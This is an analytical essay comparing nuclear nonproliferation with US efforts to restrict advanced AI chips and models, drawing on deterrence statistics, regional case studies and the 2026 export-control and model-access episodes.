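The war in Ukraine is a better test of what happens when the aggressor has nuclear weapons. In 2022 Russia did what Aspin had imagined Iraq doing, but with thousands of warheads instead of six. The United States armed Ukraine generously but refused to fight. President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war, and that he meant to prevent one. This doesn't refute Posen, because Russia is not a small nuclear power and the United States had no treaty with Ukraine.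 But it is some evidence against Utgoff's more general claim that an aggressor's nuclear weapons make American intervention more likely.

In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park uses the wars in Ukraine and Iran to extend the older stability-instability paradox, which holds that two rivals that deter each other from nuclear war may feel safer fighting smaller wars. Park argues that this can happen even when one side has no nuclear weapons, as long as it has nuclear-armed backers. The backers' arsenals create a "strategic ceiling" that stops the war from spreading across the world but still allows a long and brutal conventional war, such as the one in Ukraine.

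The war has also shown that nuclear weapons fail to deter many attacks. The National Interest quotes Waltz's claim that a large conventional army is useless against a nuclear power, since the stronger side must fear escalation. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Iran has also fired missiles at Israel, which has had the bomb since the 1960s. Neither nuclear power faced conquest, which may be why it didn't use its weapons. But nuclear-armed states evidently tolerate considerable violence on their own territory, and an opponent that knows this has more freedom to attack than Waltz thought.

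### South Korea and Japan

Aspin and Posen focused on what an outside power loses from proliferation. Kroenig expects weak states to lose less, and the neighbours of North Korea and Iran are a good test of this.

South Korea is a poor example of a weak state. Its large modern army could fight a ground war in the North, which makes it powerful relative to North Korea by Kroenig's definition. His theory therefore predicts that South Korea will be strongly concerned about the North's nuclear weapons, as it has been. It has spent heavily on missile defence and on missiles for striking the North's launchers and leaders, and many South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

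North Korea's nuclear weapons have harmed South Korea mainly by making it less safe, rather than by limiting its ability to invade. The North's artillery could already kill many people in Seoul, but nuclear weapons could kill far more and also threaten cities in the far south. And since North Korean missiles can probably reach the United States, South Koreans have to wonder whether an American president would still keep the promise to defend them.

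Nuclear weapons may also make North Korea feel freer to launch small attacks. *The Potential Consequences of a Nuclear Armed Iran* describes how Pakistan's generals armed insurgents in Kashmir partly because they expected India to hold back for fear of nuclear war. In 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors, an attack that international investigators blamed on North Korea. Later that year the North shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. South Korea's response was limited both times. But North Korea was willing to launch such attacks before it had nuclear weapons. It sent commandos to kill the South's president in 1968, and its agents bombed a visiting South Korean delegation in Burma in 1983.

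Japan is a clearer test of Kroenig's account, which implies that it should have been among the less worried states because it has neither an army that could invade North Korea nor any wish to do so. North Korea has fired several missiles over Japanese territory since 1998 and has named American bases in Japan as targets. In 2022 the Japanese government decided to raise defence spending to 2% of national income and to buy missiles that could strike bases in other countries. China was probably the main reason, but Japan's strategy documents also called North Korea a graver and more imminent threat than ever before. The North Korean bomb has made Japan less safe and cost it money, even though Japan has no army that could invade.

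The Pentagon's study quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that if more countries had the bomb, the United States would be less able to coerce others but would also have less need to defend its friends, because they would have their own deterrents. As a distant power, the United States could reduce its risk by bringing its troops home, whereas Japan and South Korea would still be close to a nuclear-armed neighbour.

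### The Gulf states

The small Arab states of the Gulf fit Kroenig's category of weak states. Posen (2006), in *We Can Live with a Nuclear Iran*, accepted that a nuclear-armed Iran might try to blackmail Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. He thought the danger manageable because Iran would need vast and extraordinarily expensive improvements to defeat American forces sent to defend the Gulf states. This is reassuring only as long as Washington is willing to send those forces, so anything that reduces American freedom of action also makes the Gulf states less safe.

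Iran could try to frighten the governments in the region that provide the bases American forces need. In Utgoff's book, Stephen Walt thought that allies in the region would probably stand with a strong and ready United States even against a nuclear-armed aggressor, while Stephen Peter Rosen reached a conflicting conclusion.

The war of 2026 showed the Gulf states some of the danger of hosting American forces near a hostile Iran. Iranian missiles and drones hit Arab countries as well as American bases, and the closing of the strait cut off much of the Gulf's own trade. Iran did this without a bomb. If it could do so much damage with ordinary weapons, the Gulf states have good reason to dread what it might threaten with nuclear ones. But Iran was responding to an American and Israeli attack, which an Iranian bomb might have deterred. If so, Iran's lack of a bomb left Washington free to start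 a war, and the Gulf states suffered some of the damage. Of these cases, this one probably gives the strongest support to Kroenig's suggestion that proliferation can sometimes leave weaker states better off.

Gulf governments do not seem to believe that great powers gain most from nonproliferation. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has said repeatedly that if Iran gets a bomb, his country must have one too. The Pentagon's study estimated that most countries in the region would need ten or twenty years to build one, but it mentioned rumours that Saudi Arabia might get nuclear weapons much faster through its close ties with Pakistan. The two countries signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025. Saudi leaders would hardly take on the expense and risk of a nuclear programme, or seek protection from a second nuclear power, if they thought an Iranian bomb was mainly an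 American problem.

Kroenig's claim that weaker states are less threatened by proliferation therefore fails for the proliferator's neighbors. They also suffer most when a nuclear-armed neighbor deters a great power. If six Iraqi nuclear bombs had deterred the United States from intervening in 1991, it would have lost influence and some access to oil, while Kuwait would have remained a province of Iraq.

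## Statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons deter attack

Political scientists cannot rerun the invasion of Kuwait with a nuclear-armed Iraq, so they have looked for patterns across many conflicts. They usually study *dyads*, or pairs of states, year by year. India and Pakistan from 1990 to 2010, for example, are one dyad and 21 dyad-years. For each year, the researcher records whether neither state, one or both had nuclear weapons, and whether the two clashed.

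The debate between Waltz and Sagan left open whether having nuclear weapons makes a state bolder or only deters attacks on it, and the results bear on that question.

Most of these studies use a list of *militarized interstate disputes*, cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A dispute can be as small as the seizure of a fishing boat, and it usually counts as a war once about 1,000 people have died in battle. The list has many errors. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* changed more than 72% of the original data and suggested dropping 373 disputes, almost 15% of the total, because they did not meet the list's rules.

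### Why the raw numbers mislead

*No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) gives totals for 1954 to 2010. They score the level of conflict between each pair of states in each year from 0 (none) to 7 (the worst in their data).

| Nuclear-armed states in the pair | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

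Most nuclear states are great powers with interests and enemies in many places, while most pairs in the first row, such as Bailo and Goldsmith's example of Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. The last column therefore doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause conflict. The third row also combines very different pairs. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no conflict, including Britain and France, while India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the row's conflict in only 2% of its pair-years.

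Statistical estimates of how nuclear weapons affect the likelihood of war are very fragile. In an influential 2009 study, Robert Rauchhaus found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, point out that earlier work implied pairs of nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* (2013), they had attributed the inflated figure to a computational error. With more suitable methods, they found no significant difference in the likelihood of war.

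Numbers that large often appear when an event never happens in one group. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how much a factor multiplies the odds of an event. If no pair of nuclear-armed states in the data has fought a war, the best-fitting multiplier is zero, and the software may stop at an extremely small positive number before reaching it.

The absence of war between nuclear states would prove little. States without nuclear weapons fought 19 wars against each other between 1945 and 2010, or about one for every 27,000 pair-years in the table. At that rate, the 1,115 pair-years with two nuclear states would produce roughly 0.04 wars, so we would expect to see none even if the bomb made no difference. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, and by some counts just over 1,000 people died. If that was a war, the rate for nuclear pairs is about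 24 times the rate for non-nuclear ones. Whether nuclear pairs appear more or less prone to war than non-nuclear ones therefore depends on which death toll is used for Kargil.

### Does the bomb make its owner more aggressive?

More importantly, Bell and Miller found that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict than other pairs, but not more war.

They considered two explanations. A state with the bomb might attack opponents with stronger armies because they would be afraid to hit back. Or it might come to want more once it had the bomb, and so quarrel with countries it had previously left alone. The evidence seemed to favour the second explanation. If that is right, proliferation harms the non-nuclear states that the new nuclear power starts to bully, which supports the usual defence of the NPT.

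Kyungwon Suh reanalysed their data in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) and found that the result depends heavily on two modelling choices.

Bell and Miller's sample included every pair of states in the world, so its comparison group is full of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which would have been peaceful with or without nuclear weapons. Almost any state with active enemies looks aggressive by comparison.

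They also used *pooled* regression, which combines all the pair-years and treats them as comparable after adjusting for measured differences such as distance or military strength. If pairs also differ in unmeasured ways, such as having an old grievance, those differences can look like an effect of the bomb.

An invented example shows how pooling rivals with peaceful pairs of countries can make the bomb appear to greatly increase conflict. Suppose two rivals have disputes in five of the 50 years before one of them gets the bomb and in four of the 50 years afterwards. The data also include nine other pairs, each observed for 100 years without the bomb or any disputes. In the pooled data, the dispute rate is 8% with the bomb (four in 50) and about 0.5% without it (five in 950), so disputes appear about 15 times as likely with the bomb. Yet between the rivals, the rate fell from 10% to 8%. Real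 studies use control variables to reduce this problem, but these remove it only if they account for every relevant factor.

When Suh used methods that allow for such differences between pairs, the evidence that nuclear states start more disputes became much weaker. But the deterrent effect was robust, with other states less likely to target a nuclear-armed state. In a summary titled *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), Suh adds that nuclear states were less likely to be in disputes whether or not the opponent also had the bomb. He suggests that a nuclear threat is more believable from a state defending its own territory than from one trying to take another's.

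Suh's criticism is convincing, and Bailo and Goldsmith make much the same complaint about comparing nuclear pairs with irrelevant ones. But his result doesn't fully rule out Bell and Miller's explanation. Researchers often remove irrelevant pairs by keeping only those with a history of conflict. If the bomb leads its owner to start disputes with countries it used to ignore, that rule could discard the pairs where the effect would appear. Comparing each pair with its own past has a different drawback. It requires data from before the bomb, and post-war data include none for the United States, which has had nuclear weapons since 1945.

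A neighbour can also lose without a dispute, by giving in before anyone threatens force, and a list of disputes would not include such cases. In *Winning with the bomb*, a study of crisis outcomes, Beardsley and Asal (2009) found that nuclear states tend to get their way against non-nuclear opponents, and quickly. Suh's findings are therefore some evidence that a new nuclear state won't attack its neighbours, but they can't show that the neighbours have nothing to fear.

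### Restraint in crises, and the danger beforehand

Beardsley and Asal's companion article, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), examined how the opponents of nuclear states behaved in all international crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that these opponents showed restraint in turning to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Studying only crises creates a selection problem. Suppose 100 governments have a reason to challenge a nuclear-armed state, and 80 of them are cautious and 20 reckless. If the state's bomb deters the 80 before any crisis begins, only the reckless ones appear in the data. They fight often, so the bomb looks useless even though it has deterred most of the potential challengers. Beardsley and Asal corrected for two possible selection effects, but such corrections depend on assumptions about crises that never happened.

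Their findings fit Kroenig's claim that the bomb takes away the option to intervene, since he would expect that to restrain the use of violence. The steady number of crises fits less well with his claim that the bomb also weakens coercive diplomacy. Governments evidently still find it worthwhile to confront nuclear states, even if they are slower to attack them.

States with unfinished nuclear programmes had more crises than others. *Conventional Wisdom?*, a study by Sobek, Foster and Robison covering 1945 to 2001, found a similar pattern for attacks. A state's risk of attack, especially over territory, rose as it came closer to having the bomb. The risk fell sharply once it had the bomb, but not below the risk for states that never tried to get one.

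That makes building a bomb look worse than it did under the invented figures used above for Libya and Iran, which assumed that a finished arsenal cut the yearly risk of attack well below the 2% for a state with no programme. If an arsenal only brings the risk back to 2%, a state that builds the bomb has about a 60% chance of being attacked at least once in thirty years, compared with 45% for a state that never tries. But states that seek the bomb often already have more dangerous enemies, so they could still benefit from having their risk reduced to 2%.

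### Why non-nuclear states fight nuclear ones

The political scientist Paul Avey examines why states without nuclear weapons fight states that have them, which is puzzling if nuclear weapons deter attack. Between 1945 and 2010, there were 16 wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, almost as many as the 19 between states with no nuclear weapons.

In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, Avey argues that using nuclear weapons has drawbacks even against an enemy that cannot retaliate with them. It may ruin the land the state is fighting for, spread fallout to its allies or bring other powers into the war. A non-nuclear state can therefore fight a nuclear one as long as it doesn't threaten its opponent so badly that these drawbacks seem worth accepting. This is fairly easy for a weak state, but a state with a powerful army has to be more careful, because its opponent may be unable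 to stop it with conventional forces.

Avey therefore expects wars mainly where the nuclear state also has much stronger conventional forces. He uses income per head as a rough guide to military quality. The typical income gap between the two sides was three to five times as large in these wars as in wars between non-nuclear states.

In *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, Avey finds little sign that strong non-nuclear states get what they want without fighting, which is another possible explanation for the pattern. About 90% of disputes ended in a draw. Among disputes that did not become wars, the nuclear state won 41 and the non-nuclear state won 20. The non-nuclear winners were not especially strong. Their nuclear opponents typically spent eight times as much per soldier as they did, while the nuclear opponents of non-nuclear losers typically spent only four times as much.

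With only sixteen wars, a few choices can change the results. Avey also looked at how often disputes became wars, using military spending per soldier to measure strength. When the nuclear state had a large advantage, disputes were only slightly more likely to become wars if "large" means three to one, but nearly three times as likely if it means two to one. Avey's results using a common index of national power also fit his argument better when he leaves out Israel, which several times fought coalitions that scored higher on that index.

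Of these studies, Avey's comes closest to Kroenig's claim that the bomb constrains the strong more than the weak. But the strong states in Avey's argument have no nuclear weapons, like the Soviet Union during the Berlin blockade of 1948. The United States, Russia and China could answer a nuclear attack with one of their own, so a small state has more reason to hesitate before using its bomb against them. Avey's evidence doesn't show whether these three powers would therefore be less cautious.

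### When a great power faces a small arsenal

There are very few cases for testing the great-power argument directly, because a test needs a great power that might attack a state with a small arsenal. Researchers must also establish whether the small state's weapons could reach anything the great power cares about. Suh (2024), in *Achieving Minimum Deterrence*, criticises existing studies for assuming that every nuclear state can strike every opponent, and proposes measuring "nuclear reach" separately for each pair. For example, Bailo and Goldsmith count the United States and Pakistan as a nuclear pair, although Pakistan has no missile that can reach American cities. Even Suh's measure might miss a threat to American bases or allies, the kind of threat an Iraqi bomb would have posed in 1990.

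Bailo and Goldsmith examined one suitable pair, North Korea and the United States, along with India–Pakistan and China–India. They used *synthetic control*, which blends the records of several other pairs to match the real pair's conflicts before it became nuclear. They then used the blend's later record to estimate what would have happened without the bomb. They were testing the stability-instability paradox, which predicts an increase in conventional conflict, and only one of the three pairs fitted that prediction. This is mildly reassuring about the danger that nuclear weapons embolden states, but the totals they report end in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first test.

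Another selection problem is especially serious here. *Unfair fights*, a study of states still developing nuclear weapons, argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is larger. Small states that finish a bomb despite having a very strong enemy are therefore unusual. Whatever protected them while they were building it may still protect them afterward. North Korea had its artillery and its treaty with China before it had a bomb. Researchers using a statistical model could easily credit the bomb with peace that the artillery and the treaty helped to keep.

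Great powers might also keep some freedom to use limited force against nuclear rivals. *Threading the Needle*, a theoretical rather than statistical article, argues that a state coercing a nuclear rival needs both a strong "second-strike capability" and a limited operation that works. A rival that expects devastating retaliation has less reason to answer a small defeat with a nuclear strike. A great power facing ten warheads easily meets the first requirement. Its harder task is to win while keeping the operation small, short and away from the rival's nuclear forces, and the article predicts that such opportunities will be rare. There may be little room for error against a small arsenal, since accidentally destroying a few launchers could look like the start of an attempt to destroy them all.

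Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states act against each other without their own forces clashing, for example by arming a rival's enemies. Using a new measure, they find that two nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. The Cold War makes this hard to interpret, because the superpowers would have had reasons to back opposite sides in local wars even without nuclear weapons. But if nuclear weapons do push rivalry into other countries, small states could suffer from the restraint that great powers show towards each other.

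An arsenal's size may matter less than its ability to survive an attack. Kroenig has argued from the record of nuclear crises that the side with more weapons tends to win. In the working paper *Survivability not superiority*, Higgins and colleagues found that this result is no longer statistically significant once they calculate its uncertainty correctly, even using Kroenig's own classification of the cases. They tentatively suggest that a survivable arsenal matters more, though they think nuclear crises are too rare for firm conclusions. Their criticism helps Kroenig's older theory, which is harder to defend if superiority matters a lot.

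Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that nuclear weapons discourage attacks on their owners, but much weaker evidence that small arsenals constrain strong states in particular. Suh compares nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, which puts North Korea in the same group as the United States, and the strong states Avey studies have no nuclear weapons. A better test would have to rely on a handful of cases, as Kroenig's work on nuclear suppliers does.

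More years of data will not help soon. Suppose that a great power has a 1% chance each year of invading a hostile state that has no bomb. Researchers would need to observe about 300 years of hostility towards states with small arsenals before the chance of seeing no invasions by luck alone fell below 5%. The United States and North Korea since 2006, the United States and China from 1964 to 1971, and the Soviet Union and China from 1964 to 1989 together supply just over fifty. For now, the claim that a few bombs can stop a great power has to rest mainly on the logic of deterrence and on what officials have said they feared.

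## Keeping advanced AI chips and models from other states

No treaty divides states into those that may have frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) and those that may not. The closest equivalent to the NPT is the combination of American export rules and a few American companies' decisions about whom to serve. Both limit the spread of advanced chips or models without requiring those who have them to give them up. If the great-power argument carries over to AI, these limits should do more for American freedom of action than for the security of the countries they restrict.

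### Chip controls after November 2026

Companies train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the government fears buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt.

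Exporters also need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

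Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not buy at home. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule is expected to hurt Chinese companies that train their models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Smuggling was another worry. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Ang (2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Indonesian officials who raided the company's Indonesian subsidiary found server racks with no chips in them.

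The United States has also been willing to sell some chips to China. One condition for a licence, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, is that a seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. Letting a rival have half as many bombs would not count as nonproliferation. The aim was evidently to stay ahead of China, which is the third gain distinguished at the start, *gaining relative to rivals*.

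The chip rules resemble the Cold War embargo on selling computers to the Soviet bloc more than the NPT. The NPT grew out of cooperation in the 1960s between the two strongest states, which wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. With chips, one leading AI state is trying to hold back the other, and Malaysia and Brazil matter mainly because chips might reach its rival through them.

The exemption for American companies puts local firms in these countries at a disadvantage. A Malaysian firm, for example, needs a licence for chips that an American-owned data centre in Malaysia can install without one. The chips may still end up in Malaysia, but an American company will decide who uses them. That adds to American influence even if Malaysia never considered using AI against anyone.

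A scheme closer to the NPT existed briefly. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing. Companies and American allies protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule removed most of it.

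### Weights, open models and the June directive

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Unlike stolen bomb-grade uranium, which is enough for only a certain number of bombs, stolen weights can be copied without limit. The owner may not notice the theft, since nothing is missing. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which is one reason to control both chips and models.

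The 2025 framework imposed an export control on the weights of certain advanced models, and the November rule removed it. Companies are now mostly responsible for protecting their weights from theft, but this protection does not restrict access to models whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American systems, so a government that cannot get those systems can still get something close to them.

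China's position looks a little like that of the nuclear suppliers. Kroenig would expect a state to spread a technology that constrains a stronger rival more than it constrains the state itself, and Chinese models make other countries less dependent on American ones. But companies also release models openly to win users, much as Gheorghe thought nuclear suppliers competed for market share, so open release fits both explanations.

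Washington went much further for two and a half weeks in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a licence requirement of this breadth unprecedented. The department was now treating a foreigner's use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had long advised companies that letting foreigners use software that way was not.

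Officials had heard that a technique could get round Fable's safeguards and let people use the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. DW reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

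For a few days, some American power and water companies could use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in their networks while most of their foreign counterparts could not. The order made no exception for allies, and its effect was to protect Americans first. But officials issued it hurriedly in response to a reported security problem and soon dropped it, so it is poor evidence of a settled plan to keep other countries weak.

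### Fable and Mythos

Companies can also release a model selectively. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations doing defensive security work or biomedical research must apply for it.

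Ordinary users seem to lose very little. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. The difference lies in the restricted work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cybersecurity tasks, because the skills defenders use to find and fix flaws also let attackers exploit them. Vetted security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

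The NPT faces the same problem with enrichment plants, which it allows under inspection. Mythos users must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can watch for misuse. But Anthropic grants access to organisations rather than states, whereas the NPT gives Brazil itself a right to civilian nuclear technology. A Brazilian hospital network can apply for access to Mythos, but if Anthropic refuses, neither the network nor the Brazilian government has a treaty to appeal to.

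Access has also tended to reach Americans first. Anthropic says it first released Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders "in collaboration with the US government". At the end of November 2026, the company offered Mythos 5.2 to American government security teams in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). But before the June order, it had extended an earlier version to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model widely but limit the strongest cyber capabilities at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

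A country denied access to Mythos loses a tool it might have used for both attack and defense. The NPT involved no such tradeoff, because a nuclear bomb is no use for finding and disarming other countries' bombs. If a leading state's intelligence agencies can find flaws that their targets cannot, withholding the tool from those targets preserves the agencies' ability to spy and attack, whatever the company intended.

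### Superintelligence Strategy

The best-known argument for treating AI somewhat like nuclear technology is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They propose deterrence between the great powers, nonproliferation, and competition in which states build up their own economies and militaries.

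Their nonproliferation proposals mainly target "rogue actors" such as terrorists. They want governments to track high-end AI chips much as they track bomb material, and to stop chip smuggling. They want companies to guard model weights against theft and to build in safeguards to keep users from getting help with making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. They argue that the United States and China both have reason to do this, since terrorists might attack either.

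That is close to what Frank Aiken feared in 1958, when he warned that the bomb would eventually reach revolutionary groups. By this reasoning small states gain too, perhaps a great deal. But terrorists do not apply for licences, so governments have to write licensing rules for companies and countries. As a result, a Malaysian data centre faces restrictions meant to keep chips from somebody else.

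The proposal on deterrence concerns the great powers themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would alarm its rivals, who might fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing the data centres. If every state expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. The three call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI states are already in it.

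The name is slightly misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while this threat is to wreck a project before it succeeds, as Israel did to Iraq's reactor in 1981. The record of such threats is mixed. Iran kept enriching uranium despite knowing for years that Israel and the United States might attack its enrichment plants. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to those two countries, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. An AI project may also be harder to judge from outside than a centrifuge plant. If a rival cannot tell how close the project is to succeeding, the rival may strike too late or for no good reason.

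Few states could credibly make the threat against the United States. They would have to know what was happening inside an American laboratory, be able to do lasting damage, and survive the American response. China probably qualifies. Russia might, since it has capable hackers and long-range missiles. North Korea also has hackers, and its nuclear weapons would make Washington hesitate to retaliate, but it probably knows much less about the laboratories. Britain, France and Israel could do serious damage but depend on the United States. Indonesia or Brazil could hardly make the threat.

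Most of the plausible candidates have nuclear weapons, probably not by coincidence. Bombing an American data centre would be an act of war, and only a state that can already deter the United States would dare to threaten it. The NPT has therefore also left its non-nuclear members less able to take part in this form of deterrence. They would have to rely on China and the United States to restrain each other, and would share the consequences if sabotage started a war.

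Data centres that American companies build abroad are one exception to this pattern, because a regional power may be able to reach them. Iran's missiles and drones reached the Gulf states in 2026, though Iran could not hit Texas.

### Could second-rank AI deter an invasion?

The great-power argument about nuclear weapons depends on a small arsenal being enough to deter an intervention. For the argument to apply to AI, a weaker state would have to be able to deter an intervention with a system well behind the frontier, most obviously by threatening a cyberattack.

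A cyberattack would usually do much less damage than a nuclear strike. In the worked example used for Kroenig's theory, a 0.6% chance of a nuclear strike was enough to deter a great power from an intervention that would otherwise leave it 6 ahead. If a cyberattack did 20 in damage on the same scale, through power cuts, lost business and closed hospitals, the chance of an attack would have to exceed 30% to deter the intervention. An attack that did less than 6 in damage could not deter it even if the attack were certain.

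The threat of a cyberattack is easier to believe than a nuclear threat, because a state that causes a power cut does not risk being annihilated in return. The great power may therefore realistically put the probability of a cyberattack at 30% or more. But a great power that has decided to overthrow a government has usually accepted some losses already, and hackers would have to add a lot to those losses to deter it.

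A state would also find it difficult to prove that it has the weapon. A nuclear test shows that a bomb works without weakening the next one, but a state that shows how it can get into an American power company reveals to the company what it needs to repair. Glaser and Fetter noticed the same problem with a smuggled bomb. A state could attack a minor target to show what it can do, but that might provoke the intervention it wants to prevent.

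Advances in AI can also make older models less useful to an attacker. A model that was excellent at finding software flaws last year may now face defenders whose newer model has found most of them, whereas a bomb that could destroy Chicago in 1970 could still destroy it today, no matter how many bombs the United States has built since. Models are improving quickly. On a test of whether models can rediscover publicly catalogued software flaws, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and its successor 89.6%.

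An old model can still do harm, however. Suppose that a weaker model finds 50 useful flaws in the networks of a country's power companies, and that the defenders, using a better model, have a 95% chance of having already fixed each one. There is still a 92% chance that at least one is open. Even if the probability for each flaw is 99%, the chance is about 40%. As in the earlier calculation about striking ten nuclear weapons, near perfection is not quite good enough. But an open flaw may do much less damage than a surviving bomb, which can destroy a city, because the flaw may only let the attacker into the billing system.

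Second-rank AI probably loses its value quickly against a well-defended military network and much more slowly against a small hospital that seldom updates its software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare for cheaper attacks. They may be right, but the ability to hurt an enemy's hospitals is a cruel and rather weak deterrent, and using it may unite the enemy's public behind the war.

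A weaker state may gain more from using AI for defence, in Waltz's sense, than for deterrence. In the example, the great power expected to lose 4 in conventional fighting and gain 10. If AI-guided drones and better planning raised its losses to 10, it would have no net gain, and the defender would not have to threaten any city. The defender could do this without the best AI, as long as its AI was good enough to inflict heavy losses for each kilometre the invader took. Fixing security flaws in its own networks would also help, because an invader would want to disable its radar and communications first.

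The invader would also have AI, and more chips to run it on, so nobody can be sure which side would benefit more. If defenders benefit more, limiting the spread of AI protects the great powers' ability to invade, as the great-power argument suggests. If attackers benefit more, a small state might be safer if nobody had AI, but limiting its spread would not achieve that, because the leading states keep theirs.

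The analogy would be much stronger if AI helped a state make another weapon. A government that used a second-rank model to develop a dangerous pathogen, or to finish a nuclear bomb sooner, would have a deterrent that still worked after a better model came out. Keeping the model from that government would then be nonproliferation in the ordinary sense. This is a good reason for safeguards on biology in particular. The state's neighbours would have as much to fear from its weapon as a distant great power would.

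Kroenig lists five ways proliferation hurts strong states, and the loss of influence seems to apply best to AI. A country with its own capable AI needs American chips and models less, whether or not it could stop an American army.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The case for worrying about who has the most advanced models is more concrete when it comes to secrets. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the American government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

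Three American agencies had already issued a warning on 2 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the laboratories then coordinated to calm fears.

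Whoever learns of the weakness first can repair its own systems first. Both companies have moved up their switch to newer, unaffected standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. A government that understood the weakness early might also be able to read other countries' messages, perhaps including ones it had recorded years before. The NSA protects American secrets and collects foreign ones, so it has a reason to want both advantages, but nothing public shows that it has used the discovery to read foreign messages. A government that knows of the weakness can also gain influence by choosing which friendly governments to tell.

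Withholding the method helps other countries too. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States learns of a weakness in month 0 and takes ten months to replace the affected systems. Everyone else hears a general warning in month 3, and a small state then needs three years to replace its own. A hostile power works out the method independently in month 12. The United States has finished by then, but the small state remains exposed to that power for another 27 months.

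| | United States | Small state |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish the method in month 3 | 7 months | 36 months |
| Companies withhold the method | None | 27 months |

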